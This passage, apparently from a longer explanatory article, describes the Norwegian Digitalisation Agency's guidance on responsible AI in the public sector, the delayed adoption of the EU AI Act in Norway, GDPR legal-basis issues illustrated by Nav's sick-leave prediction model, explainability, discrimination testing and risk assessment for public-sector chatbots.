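# Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) guidance on responsible AI in the public sector

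## What the guidance is and what force it has

The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digitaliseringsdirektoratet, or Digdir) is the government agency that helps Norway's public bodies digitise their work and services. Since 2023 it has published guidance on developing and using artificial intelligence responsibly in the public sector. The guidance is for state agencies, municipalities and other public bodies that build or buy AI systems or let their staff use general tools such as chatbots. It includes recommendations on topics such as accountability and equal treatment, help with explaining what a system does and assessing its risks, and advice on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request.

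The guidance is non-binding advice, and a public body that follows it must still make sure that its system is lawful. Uniandes' *Guidance for the Responsible Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Colombian university's catalogue of public-sector AI instruments, lists the guidance as "in force" but not mandatory. Similarly, under the internal AI policy of the Norwegian Tax Administration (Skatteetaten), staff who follow the policy's principles must still assess each use of AI against the law.

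### From open beta to ki.norge.no

The earliest dated text is a draft of 6 June 2023 in Jens Andresen Osberg's *Spesifikke retningslinjer for bruk av generativ kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor* (2023), a discussion thread on Datalandsbyen, an online forum about public data. Osberg, a lawyer and technologist at Digdir, proposed advice on generative AI and asked readers for comments, changes and further suggestions. Digdir was also following the European Commission's internal guidelines and a set of ethical guidelines planned by the EU and the United States, and intended to update its advice accordingly.

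Two weeks later, on 21 June, Osberg's *Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor* presented the whole guidance as an "open beta", a software term for a product the public can use before it is finished. Digdir depended on outside comments, especially for the concrete advice, and had to fit its text to other resources in Norway and abroad. It also wanted to be able to change individual pieces of advice at short notice because the technology was developing so fast.

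Alexandra Schultz, also a lawyer at Digdir, gave a presentation under the same title that shows how the guidance had grown. In June 2023 the advice on generative AI had a general part and parts on text, images and code. Schultz lists a fifth part on fine-tuning foundation models, which means training a large general-purpose model further for a particular task. Schultz also announced changes to the risk assessment part, more concrete advice throughout, and new material on intellectual property and effects on society. Digdir had until then received comments through Datalandsbyen, but it needed more and now planned to seek them out.

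It is uncertain how much of that programme Digdir carried out. Uniandes, citing Digdir's page as of 20 January 2025, still lists the version as "Åpen beta" (open beta), a year and a half after the launch. According to the same record, the guidance covers every stage of an AI system's life from planning to evaluation, but not the final stage, when a body takes the system out of use.

In June 2026 the government launched KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a unit within Digdir that advises public and private bodies on AI, and guidance for the public sector now has a portal at ki.norge.no. KI Norge's short description of the portal, *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, promises articles, documented cases from Norwegian public bodies, a sandbox area, and step-by-step guides for employees on adopting and using AI. It does not mention the 2023 open beta, which had its own address on digdir.no.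 Neither the description nor the Uniandes record makes clear whether the new guides replace the older text, incorporate it or exist alongside it. A public body that cites "Digdir's guidance" in a tender or risk assessment would do well to name the page and the date.

### The four parts, and what advice can do

Osberg said the starting points for the open beta were that it should stay close to the legislation and be concrete. Both presentations divide the beta into four parts.

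One part of the guidance gives advice on accountability, equal treatment and digital inclusion. Schultz notes that this list of themes is not exhaustive and that the advice differs by role. The roles come from the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which does not yet apply in Norway. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as most public bodies do.

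One part covers transparency and explainability, which Schultz calls a main problem because a public body that cannot see how a system reaches its results cannot judge whether using it is lawful. The part on risk assessment covers what risk means for AI specifically, relevant technical standards and upcoming legislation. The remaining part, on generative AI, is based on the view that a total ban would be a *bjørnetjeneste*, a well-meant favour that does harm. It aims to make employees understand how the tools work and think about how they use them.

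An example in Schultz's slides shows why a public body might want guidance as well as the law. Section 25 of the Public Administration Act covers the reasons an authority must give for its decisions, and Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers people's access to information about how others use their data. A lawyer can read the two together and conclude that people must get enough information to either accept a decision or challenge it. But the developer still doesn't know which method of explainable AI to use to show what led a model to its output. Digdir intends its guidance to help with practical questions like this.

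Schultz considers guidance quicker, more flexible and more concrete than legislation. Digdir can rewrite a page in a week, while a statute takes years. But guidance must stay within the law and has less authority, and Schultz lists "risk" as a further drawback. Digdir cannot permit what a statute forbids or excuse a public body from a legal duty, however sensible the exception might seem. Where a provision is vague, Digdir can suggest a reading, but a supervisory authority or a court may interpret it differently. KI Norge claims that its portal offers "authoritative, government-verified information", which may fairly describe the quality of the information but gives the advice no legal force.

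### The strategies behind it

Several headings in Digdir's guidance come from the principles for responsible AI in Norway's first national AI strategy. The Solberg government presented the strategy in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, according to Jørgenrud's *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* (2026). It set out seven principles, taken from the European Commission's expert group: human autonomy and control, technical safety, privacy, transparency, inclusion and equal treatment, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The strategy also assigned work to Digdir. According to Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024), a list of what became of each measure, Digdir has since 2021 housed a resource centre for data sharing with expertise in how law, technology and administrative processes fit together.

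The national digitalisation strategy for 2024–2030, *Fremtidens digitale Norge*, set a higher ambition, for Norway to lead in the safe and responsible development and use of AI. The government also set a goal for 80 per cent of the public sector to use AI by 2025. In a podcast that Digdir published after the strategy came out, however, Ellen Strålberg said that perhaps 36 per cent of state bodies had adopted AI, at least to some extent, and that the share was lower among municipalities. Experience is also uneven. The OECD found that 58 Norwegian organisations had registered AI projects by 2023, but 12 of them accounted for 60 per cent of the projects. In most public bodies, the guidance therefore has to serve people with little AI experience of their own.

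Digdir has little room to instruct agencies under other ministries, which probably partly explains why its guidance is advisory. *Kunstig intelligens*, a 2024 audit of AI in central government by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen), describes a division of labour that long predates AI. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance coordinates IT policy, but each ministry is responsible for its own sector.

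In October 2026 the government announced a new national AI strategy, due in the first half of 2027. It asked the public to say by 20 November how ambitious Norway should be, what the country needs and which measures should come first (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*). Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister of digitalisation, wants the strategy to apply across all sectors and said that widespread use of AI raises new questions of "security, power and control". Until the strategy is published, the 2020 principles remain the government's most recent statement at the strategic level.

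### Why the AI Act does not yet apply

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the EEA Agreement, a treaty between the EU and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU regulation does not automatically become Norwegian law. The EEA Joint Committee, where the parties decide jointly, must first add the regulation to the Agreement, with any adaptations they have negotiated. Norway must then give it effect in national law. According to the ministry's EEA note of December 2024, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU legislation, Norway must also make a reservation under Article 103 of the Agreement for the AI Act. A decision with such a reservation does not bind Norway until parliament, the Storting, consents.

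The government had planned to have a Norwegian AI act in force by now. *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), a press release of 26 March from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, gave late summer 2026 as the target, with the aim of being "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". The ministry sent a draft act, KI-loven, out for consultation on 30 June 2025. According to TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* (2025), a response from an industry association, the draft would make the EU AI Act apply as Norwegian law. The welfare agency Nav largely supported the draft. Its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) particularly welcomed open-ended powers to issue regulations, which the government could use as experience with the Act grows.

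No law was in place by the end of summer 2026. In Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), Karianne Tung, then the minister, gave a new timetable, with another consultation in the autumn and the aim of presenting a bill to the Storting in spring 2027. She said progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU over adaptations and over incorporating the Act into the EEA Agreement. In June, the Storting's information service had found it unclear when the Act would be incorporated. A bill presented in spring 2027 would still need a vote and a date of entry into force, so public bodies cannot yet plan around a fixed date.

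Norway held another consultation because the EU had meanwhile changed the Act. The EU adopted the amending regulation, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Norwegian government opened its consultation on the changes on 30 October. Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, points out that this alters no existing Norwegian rule, and reports that the ministry attributes the EU's postponement to delays in common technical standards, compliance guidance and arrangements for national supervision.

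The most important change concerns high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. *AI-omnibus*, a summary by the Danish business federation Dansk Industri, gives the new dates for these systems and for watermarking. Digi.no's overview covers the earlier steps.

| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, including some forms of manipulation and biometric identification |
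| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Watermarking of AI-generated content |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in products under sector legislation, such as machinery, lifts and toys |

None of these dates is currently binding on Norwegian municipalities. But Norwegian companies must follow the Act when their systems are for use in the EU, so a public body's supplier may well already follow it.

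Existing law still applies to AI during the delay. Tung told the news agency NTB that data protection law, the Penal Code and the Copyright Act apply to the development and use of AI as they do to anything else. Public authorities have further obligations. Skatteetaten says its own include the need for a legal basis, the duty to give reasons, the right to be heard and to appeal, confidentiality, the ban on discrimination, the right to privacy, and the rules on public access to documents and on archives. Public bodies must already check their use of AI against these duties, and the AI Act may later add others.

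### Who advises and who supervises

KI Norge's task is to advise and encourage. The government assigned Digdir to set it up so that AI would be adopted faster in the public and private sectors, as its director, Hans Christian Holte, explained in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use* (Kragh, 2026). At the launch, Tung said it was meant for organisations that want to use AI but do not know whether they are allowed to or where to begin, or cannot afford consultants (*Slik blir KI Norge*, Teknisk Ukeblad). Four months into the job, Holte still saw much uncertainty in workplaces about how to introduce AI. *Ser at flere sjefer ikke veit hva lovlig KI-bruk er* (Nag, 2026) reports that several managers do not know which uses of AI are lawful.

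The government wants KI Norge to do more, and its budget proposal for 2027 contains NOK 45.1 million for the unit and an increase of NOK 30 million for work on AI safety. With that money KI Norge would evaluate models and advise on their risks and on which models suit which purposes. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Ruud (2026) says this is a lot to ask of what Holte himself describes as a small organisation. Lasse Ruud runs an AI company and has an interest in the matter, but the objection bears directly on the force of the guidance. Ruud argues that if advice carries weight because it comes from the state, a municipality should at least be able to see how KI Norge arrived at it; otherwise the judgement of a few people acquires the standing of a national recommendation. Ruud also asks whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided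 against a purchase on Holte's advice, which is a fair test for a unit that has to both promote AI and warn against it.

The government has chosen Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, rather than Digdir to coordinate supervision under the AI Act together with the authorities for each sector, and to be Norway's contact point for EU bodies. Norsk akkreditering will handle accreditation. Nkom has little to supervise until KI-loven is in force, since there are no Norwegian AI Act duties to enforce yet.

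Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, already enforces the GDPR. It can order a public body to stop processing personal data or fine it for breaking the rules, whether or not AI is involved. The ministry expects it to cooperate with Digdir and Nkom, and their work overlaps. At the seminar documented in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Ansvarlig bruk av generativ KI* (2024), for example, Osberg spoke for Digdir on how the public sector should approach AI, and Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, spoke on privacy and fundamental rights. But if Digdir and Datatilsynet interpret a data protection rule differently, only Datatilsynet can enforce its interpretation.

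## Establishing that an AI use is lawful

A public body that wants to use AI on personal data needs a legal basis before it starts, and it must be able to tell Datatilsynet what that basis is. Legal barriers to using data were a shared problem at workshops that researchers held in 2024 with Nav, Skatteetaten, the police unit Kripos, two health agencies and Datatilsynet. Digdir's guidance can help a body ask the right questions, but most of the answers are in the GDPR, the Public Administration Act and sector-specific statutes.

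### Separate grounds for developing and using a model

Digdir's advice on legal basis follows the law closely. For example, Osberg's June 2023 draft would let employees enter personal data into a generative AI tool only with a sufficient legal basis, which the GDPR already requires.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the possible legal grounds for processing personal data. Public authorities carrying out their tasks cannot rely on "legitimate interests", as companies often can. Consent seldom works either, because people who depend on an authority cannot easily refuse. Authorities therefore usually rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority. Under Article 6(3), the task must also have a basis in national law (or EU law, for member states). Sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, also needs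 an exception under Article 9.

The national provision need not mention AI, but it must be clear enough for people to foresee how the authority will use their data. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer the provision should be. In *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*, Datatilsynet (2022) applied this test to a system for predicting the length of sick leave. The report comes from Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox, in which it works through legal questions with selected AI projects. Nav entered the sandbox with a tool that was almost ready for use and its own thorough legal assessment.

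Nav must hold a meeting with the sick person, the employer and usually the doctor by the 26th week of an absence, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". It must decide in week 17 whether the meeting will be needed. Nav suspected it was holding too many of these meetings, so it trained a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last. In an early design, a Nav counsellor would decide after seeing the prediction, three factors pointing to a longer absence, three pointing to a shorter one, and the employer's and sick person's views on whether a meeting was needed.

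Nav relied on Article 6(1)(e) and, for health data, on Article 9(2)(b), which covers duties and rights under social security law. For support in national law, it cited its duty to hold the meeting (section 8-7 a of the National Insurance Act), its general power to collect information (section 21-4 of the same Act) and its duty to clarify the facts before deciding a case (section 17 of the Public Administration Act). It also cited a provision on personal data in the statute governing Nav.

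Datatilsynet examined development and use separately. When a counsellor uses the model, Nav processes data about a person whose need for a meeting it has to assess anyway. Nav argued that it needed no special provision for the method as long as the processing was necessary and proportionate, and Datatilsynet agreed that Nav could have a legal basis for using the model this way. To train the model, however, Nav would process diagnoses, absence histories and free text from sick notes about many people who were no longer on sick leave. On a natural reading, provisions about assessing one person's need for a meeting do not cover this, and Datatilsynet doubted that they were specific enough.

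That doubt affects the whole project, because Datatilsynet said Nav could use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. *KI, samfunnssikkerhet og personvern*, a presentation by Gulbrandsen, an engineer at Datatilsynet, calls Nav's position a "Catch-22" because Nav had authority to use machine-learning models but none to train them. The sandbox conclusion is advisory, and Nav remains responsible for the assessment. But Datatilsynet thought further development would need clear support in legislation, and that the consultation and debate involved would give such use of AI democratic backing. It saw this as a general problem for public bodies, since the laws that let them process personal data rarely allow for machine learning.

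Private developers can run into a similar problem. In a later sandbox project, the company Juridisk ABC wanted to train a tool called LawAi on court decisions. According to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service, legitimate interests might cover training on the ordinary personal data in the decisions, but none of the Article 9 exceptions covered training on the sensitive data. Küçüksu and Olsen describe a "digital graveyard" of Danish public AI and automation projects slowed by doubts about their legal basis.

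The typical mistake is to find a good legal basis for using a system and assume that it also covers training. Buying a finished model does not always avoid this problem. Udir, the Norwegian directorate for education, warns that if a language model trains on a school's data, the school's owner needs a legal basis for sharing the data and the supplier needs one for its own use. A public body can find such a gap by writing down, for each phase, whose data it will process, for what purpose and under which provision. Nav found its gap when the tool was nearly finished, but doing this exercise before training wastes much less work.

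### Purpose, data minimisation and the DPIA

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a public body must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. For example, a body collects a sick note to provide a person with benefits and follow-up. Training a model on that note years later is a further purpose, and the body must justify the reuse even if the original collection was lawful.

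To follow this principle, a body must also be able to track where its data goes. Gulbrandsen quotes an internal Facebook document in which staff admitted that they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, so they could not confidently promise that a given type of data would not be used for a given purpose. A municipality would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it copied case files into a shared training set without recording where each field came from.

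Data minimisation means using only the data that the purpose requires. This is hard to apply in machine learning, since developers often do not know which variables will help until they have tried them. For example, the free text in sick notes may improve a prediction, but it can also contain details about a person's life that have nothing to do with the meeting. Udir advises schools to choose language models that store as little information as possible.

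Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA, a data protection impact assessment, when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It is always mandatory in three situations:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas

Nav's training data alone appears to meet the second condition. Gulbrandsen gives the use of machine learning, a new technology, as the reason for a DPIA in another sandbox project, with the security company Secure Practice.

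The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purposes, and consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It must then assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to deal with them. If the risk is still high after those measures, the body must consult Datatilsynet before starting the processing.

Training is also processing, so the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has to come before it. A common mistake is to write the DPIA shortly before launch and describe only the finished system. An inspection can reveal that training was left out. Gulbrandsen's example questions for supervising algorithms include whether the body has carried out a DPIA, whether the effects are clear to the people affected, and whether developers kept training, test and validation data separate.

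### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The most useful exception for a public body is a law that authorises such decisions and protects people's rights. Automation is not new in Norway, though most of it has so far not used AI. Advokatforeningen's *Årstalen 2025* (2025), the bar association's annual speech, mentions Nav's automated handling of questions about old-age pensions and an immigration system called Ada that grants family reunification.

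Nav's model was meant to support a counsellor's decision, which would keep it outside Article 22 as long as the counsellor really decided. Datatilsynet worried that a counsellor with many cases, and a model that usually seems right, might come to accept every recommendation. The decision would then be automated in practice. Datatilsynet recommended training, understandable information about each prediction, and routines for checking whether this was happening. One simple routine would be to count how often counsellors depart from the model's recommendation. If they almost never do, the public body should find out why.

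Nav wanted to automate the decision fully in the long run, and whether Article 22 applied would depend on the outcome. People called to a meeting have a duty to attend and could, in the extreme case, lose sickness benefit if they stay away, which could be serious enough for the article to apply. It might not apply to those who aren't called, because they have no new duty and can still ask for a meeting, provided that the right to ask is real. Datatilsynet left it to Nav to judge whether it could separate the two outcomes in practice.

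Health data creates another obstacle that the sandbox report does not discuss. Under Article 22(4), a fully automated decision may use sensitive data only with the person's explicit consent or on the basis of a law serving a substantial public interest. Nav relied on a different exception for health data, Article 9(2)(b).

The law has also developed since the report. Datatilsynet reasoned in 2022 that the decision about the meeting could trigger Article 22, but the prediction alone could not. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in C-634/21, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision when someone else draws strongly on it to decide about a contract. A public body should therefore be careful about relying on a caseworker's involvement to avoid Article 22 if the caseworker draws strongly on the score.

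### What an explanation must achieve

Schultz draws the standard that people must be able to accept or challenge a decision from section 25 of the Public Administration Act and Article 15 of the GDPR. Section 25 applies to an individual decision (*enkeltvedtak*), which settles a particular person's rights or duties. The authority must give the rules and facts behind the decision, and should mention the main considerations behind any use of discretion. Article 15 entitles people, at least for automated decisions under Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

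Section 25 is still in force. The Storting passed a new Public Administration Act in June 2025 (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 119*, 2025), but it takes effect only in 2027. In *Ny forvaltningslov*, a presentation for municipalities from the county governor in Agder, Pedersen (2026) says the new Act keeps the main features of the old one. A system that a public body starts building now will probably be used mostly under the new Act, so its documentation should be easy to update.

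Schultz's standard leaves the choice of technique open, and the available techniques give quite different results. Shapley values divide a prediction among the variables according to how much each raised or lowered it. LIME, which Gulbrandsen also presents, fits a simple model around one case to approximate the complex model there. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Developers can also avoid the need for these techniques by choosing a model simple enough to read directly.

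Each of these may describe the model well without explaining the decision. Suppose Nav tells a woman on sick leave that her diagnosis and earlier absences increased the predicted length of her absence. This tells her something about the prediction, but the legal question is whether a meeting is obviously unnecessary. Datatilsynet points out that a long absence does not always mean a meeting is needed. Pregnant women, for instance, may have long absences for which a meeting is clearly pointless. The decision about the meeting is not an *enkeltvedtak*, so section 25 would not apply to it directly, but explanations of predictions can also fail to explain decisions about benefits or permits.

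*eXplego*, a talk by Løland and Prabhu about choosing explanation methods, given at an event organised by Digdir, presents the views of different users. A caseworker shown grouped Shapley values wonders why the model emphasised factors that the caseworker would not have. The lawyer in the slides says that a review of selected methods for explaining single outcomes of complex models, including approximations and counterfactuals, suggests that they do not meet the Public Administration Act's requirement to give reasons. The advice is to choose simpler models for automated decisions. This is a legal assessment of some methods, not a court ruling, but it is a good reason to involve a lawyer before choosing the model.

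In February 2025 the EU Court set out what Article 15 requires for automated decisions. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. A company that refuses to explain because of trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

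The ruling gives individuals a stronger position than the sandbox report did. In 2022 Datatilsynet found a right to an individual explanation only in the GDPR's recitals, which are not legally binding, but the Court found it in Article 15 itself. The Court's judgments do not formally bind Norwegian courts, but Norwegian courts normally follow them when interpreting EEA rules such as the GDPR.

Even so, the Court did not choose a technique. Its example resembles a counterfactual explanation, one of the methods that the *eXplego* slides consider inadequate under Norwegian administrative law. A method could therefore satisfy Article 15 but fail section 25. Pasting an explanation tool's output into a decision letter as if it were the reasons would be a mistake. Testing draft letters on caseworkers and possible recipients would reveal this problem before anyone appeals. Sivilombudet's *Veiledningshefte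 Digital forvaltning* (2024), a guide from the parliamentary ombud, recommends building the rules on case handling into digital systems from the start. It also notes that other guides on digitalisation seem to contain little about the Public Administration Act.

### Equal treatment, accountability and digital inclusion

Schultz's presentation does not detail Digdir's individual recommendations on these themes, but other public bodies have published practical methods, and the legal duties apply regardless.

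The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, age, ethnicity, religion, disability and care responsibilities. *Innebygd diskrimineringsvern* (Vik, 2023), a guide from the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (LDO), gives questions for five phases: planning, training data, model development, testing and implementation. A slide presentation of the same name (2023) reduces the legal test to three questions: whether the system treats people differently, whether the difference is linked to a protected ground, and whether a lawful exception applies. It also suggests checking whether the dataset contains protected characteristics. Discrimination is still possible if it doesn't, because other variables, such as occupation or working hours, can stand in for them.

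Nav compared its model's outcomes across groups, including by sex, age and diagnosis, to test whether they were fair. It treated missing a meeting that someone needed as a more serious error than holding an unnecessary one, which fits a law that makes the meeting the default. Datatilsynet added that fairness on average is not enough, because the model could still seriously harm a person with a rare combination of factors.

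Testing for discrimination can require sensitive data. Nav can compare outcomes using characteristics already in the model, but adding a new one only for the test, such as ethnicity, requires a new assessment of whether that is lawful. Anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the sandbox project did not examine this in depth. The project also did not find an acceptable level of unfairness. Counsellors discriminate too, and a model at least makes it possible to measure differences that are now hidden in everyday work at Nav's offices, but one unfair model can repeat the same error across the whole country.

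Many bodies have not yet considered discrimination. Corneliussen, Iqbal and colleagues (2022), in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor og risiko for diskriminering*, a study for the Directorate for Children, Youth and Family Affairs, report that it was not on the agenda. For example, reviewers quoted in the slide presentation found nothing in the documentation they received to suggest that the student loan fund, Lånekassen, had considered equal treatment when it developed a machine-learning model. They remarked that simple analyses could have helped answer the question, and then did some themselves. LDO's *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025) proposes that public tenders require built-in protection against discrimination, so that bodies consider the issue before they buy anything.

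Accountability under the GDPR means that a public body must comply with the rules and be able to show that it does. A body that builds its own tool may need Digdir's advice for both providers and deployers. Gulbrandsen's supervision questions are a practical starting point. They cover whether the algorithm has a clearly defined purpose, who owns it, who has which tasks, and whether the body can trace changes to the code and settings. Bodies that make mistakes here usually assume that a supplier or adviser has taken over the responsibility, and they often don't notice until something fails and nobody can say who approved the last change.

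Digital inclusion concerns people who cannot easily use a digital service or the rights attached to it. Norwegian law requires universal design of websites and apps for the public, so people with disabilities must be able to use them. Digdir has a stronger role here than in the rest of its AI work, because its inspectorate for universal design can order a body to correct faults. But an accessible website is not always enough. In the Nav case, the argument for automating decisions not to hold a meeting depended on people being able to ask for one, and Datatilsynet noted that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to do so. Good information might partly make up for this. If Nav introduced such a system, it could also check which groups seldom asked for meetings and contact people in those groups.

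## Assessing risk and buying a system

A public body with a sound legal basis for an AI system can still be wrong to use it. The system may give bad answers, work poorly for some groups, or tie a municipality to a supplier it cannot afford to leave. Digdir wants bodies to consider these risks early, and Osberg's June 2023 draft called for a thorough risk assessment before a body adopts generative AI.

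### Digdir's risk assessment

Schultz's outline of Digdir's guidance lists the topics of the risk assessment part, but it does not set a scoring scale, a limit for acceptable risk or an interval between assessments. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024), the English edition of its audit, describes the published guide as general, with links to more detailed material from bodies such as Datatilsynet and LDO. The auditors found little concrete help in the guide with putting ethical principles into practice. A public body therefore has to take much of its method from elsewhere, and it should not present the resulting method as Digdir's.

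The body must first decide what to count as a risk. Digdir has older information security material that many bodies already know, including an Excel tool explained in *Brukarrettleiing risikovurderingsverktøy*. A sample guideline from Digdir defines operational risks as unwanted events in daily tasks and services, and the consequences of those events. Neither the tool nor the guideline is specific to AI. The auditors collected risk guidelines from agencies working with advanced AI and found that most dealt with the security of IT equipment. The guidelines only partly covered manipulated input data, accuracy that drifts over time, and biases that lead to discrimination. A body that reuses its security template should add at least these three risks.

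It must then decide whose interests to weigh. Schultz's slides set risks against gains, but the two often fall on different people, for example when a system saves the municipality time but a wrong answer harms a resident. The Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) gives its sector more specific advice. Its *Overall risk assessment using an AI system* tells health organisations to consider how a system will interact with their existing systems, procedures and staff, including its effect on staff competence. It also recommends looking for serious negative consequences early, even without enough information for a full assessment, because they could outweigh the benefits.

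Schultz's outline refers to standards without naming them. One possibility is EN ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which adapts the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI. NEK (2024), the Norwegian electrotechnical standards body, publishes a Norwegian edition. There is also a draft European standard for providers, *AI Risk Management*, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers would identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. They would also have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify the acceptable level, so a body that follows the standard closely would still have to decide that itself.

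Measures should match the risk they are meant to reduce. Better training data may help with bias, for example, but does not prevent a supplier from changing the model without notice. Risk assessment also has to continue after launch. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, an attachment to the audit, covers whether a body assesses risk at fixed intervals. It describes testing and maintenance as riskier for AI than for traditional software, because the performance of machine-learning models can change over time. It would also be sensible to repeat the assessment whenever the model, the purpose or the group of users changes.

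### The same risk with and without AI

Digdir's lawyers warn against a double standard for AI. In *Hva betyr den nye KI-loven for deg?*, Schultz shows a risk that people accept when a task is done without AI but reject when AI is involved, and comments that "we must be consistent". Osberg showed the same comparison at a March 2024 seminar, and the Norwegian government put the slides online (Regjeringen, 2024).

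This is reasonable because caseworkers also misread rules and give different answers to the same question. If a municipality rejects a chatbot because it sometimes makes mistakes, residents still wait in a telephone queue and still get some wrong answers. But the municipality cannot know whether the chatbot is better or worse unless it has checked a sample of its telephone answers.

But the risks can differ even when a chatbot and caseworkers have the same error rate. Ten caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, while a chatbot that gets one rule wrong may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about it. An update can also change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. Caseworkers are more likely to notice when a caller has misunderstood. The law also treats some uses of AI more strictly than human work, such as fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a public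 body must meet these duties even if its staff make as many errors.

Digdir's argument therefore implies that the same harm should count equally whether a person or a machine causes it, provided it is equally likely and equally easy to correct. The argument does not justify skipping checks that only AI needs. It can also be a reason to restrict an AI system. For example, a municipality that would not let an untrained temporary employee advise people on benefits without supervision should not let a chatbot do so either.

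### An invented example: 50 wrong answers

Suppose a municipality has a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a year, and two per cent of them, or 200, are wrong. Staff check the answers and correct 150 of the errors before they do any harm, which leaves 50. This means 99.5 per cent of the answers are either right or corrected in time.

Whether the chatbot is acceptable also depends on what the errors are about. If the 50 errors concern the swimming pool's opening hours, some people make a wasted trip. If they concern the deadline for appealing a decision, or who can apply for financial assistance, 50 people may lose money or a right, and some may never find out why. The municipality could reasonably accept the first chatbot and reject the second, even though their error rates are the same.

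Severity also affects which measure to choose. If one question in ten concerns rights or deadlines, and the chatbot's error rate and the share of errors caught are the same for all types of question, five of the 50 remaining errors are serious. Improving the check so that it catches 80 per cent of errors would leave 40, of which four are serious. Sending every question about rights and deadlines to a caseworker instead would leave 45 chatbot errors, none of them serious. The second measure leaves more errors but prevents much more harm, provided that the caseworkers answer correctly and have time for 1,000 more questions.

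Ruud describes a similar choice between two models. One gives clear answers but occasionally overlooks an exception in the municipality's rules, while the other is more cautious and passes more questions to caseworkers. The person responsible for the telephone queue may prefer the first model, and whoever helps residents after a wrong answer may prefer the second. Both people should take part in the risk assessment, because a technical test cannot show how much weight each concern deserves.

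### Roles and classes under the AI Act

The AI Act does not yet apply in Norway, but a system bought now may still be in use when it does. Schultz describes the Act as a product safety law, like the rules on a car's seat belt angle, emissions and tyre thickness. A car that meets those rules can still be driven drunk or through a red light, which a different kind of law prohibits. Similarly, a system that meets the AI Act's requirements can still be used unlawfully.

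A municipality that buys a finished chatbot is normally a deployer. If it has a company build one and puts it into service under its own name, it is a provider. With high-risk systems, according to Europalov's summary of Article 25, a deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it later puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially or changes its intended use.

A system's risk class under the AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. The Act bans a few uses outright. It treats as high-risk many systems in listed areas such as education, employment, essential public services, law enforcement and migration, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Systems in the listed areas may be exempt if they only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Other systems, including most chatbots, are subject to lighter requirements, such as making people aware that they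 are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Helsedirektoratet's *Regulations governing the use of AI systems* also treats intended purpose as decisive, and suggests that health organisations consider the Act's requirements while they are still planning to buy a high-risk system. *KI-forordningen kort fortalt* (Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues, 2026) explains what the Act will mean for higher education.

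A chatbot that explains how to apply for financial assistance would usually not be high-risk. If the municipality uses it to assess whether a particular resident is entitled to that assistance, the system becomes high-risk, and the municipality may become its provider because it has changed the system's purpose. This is easy to miss when a project adds functions one at a time.

Three articles of the AI Act set out most of what a public body deploying a high-risk system would have to do. This section describes them as the EU adopted them in 2024. The AI Omnibus has since amended the Act, so public bodies should check the current text.

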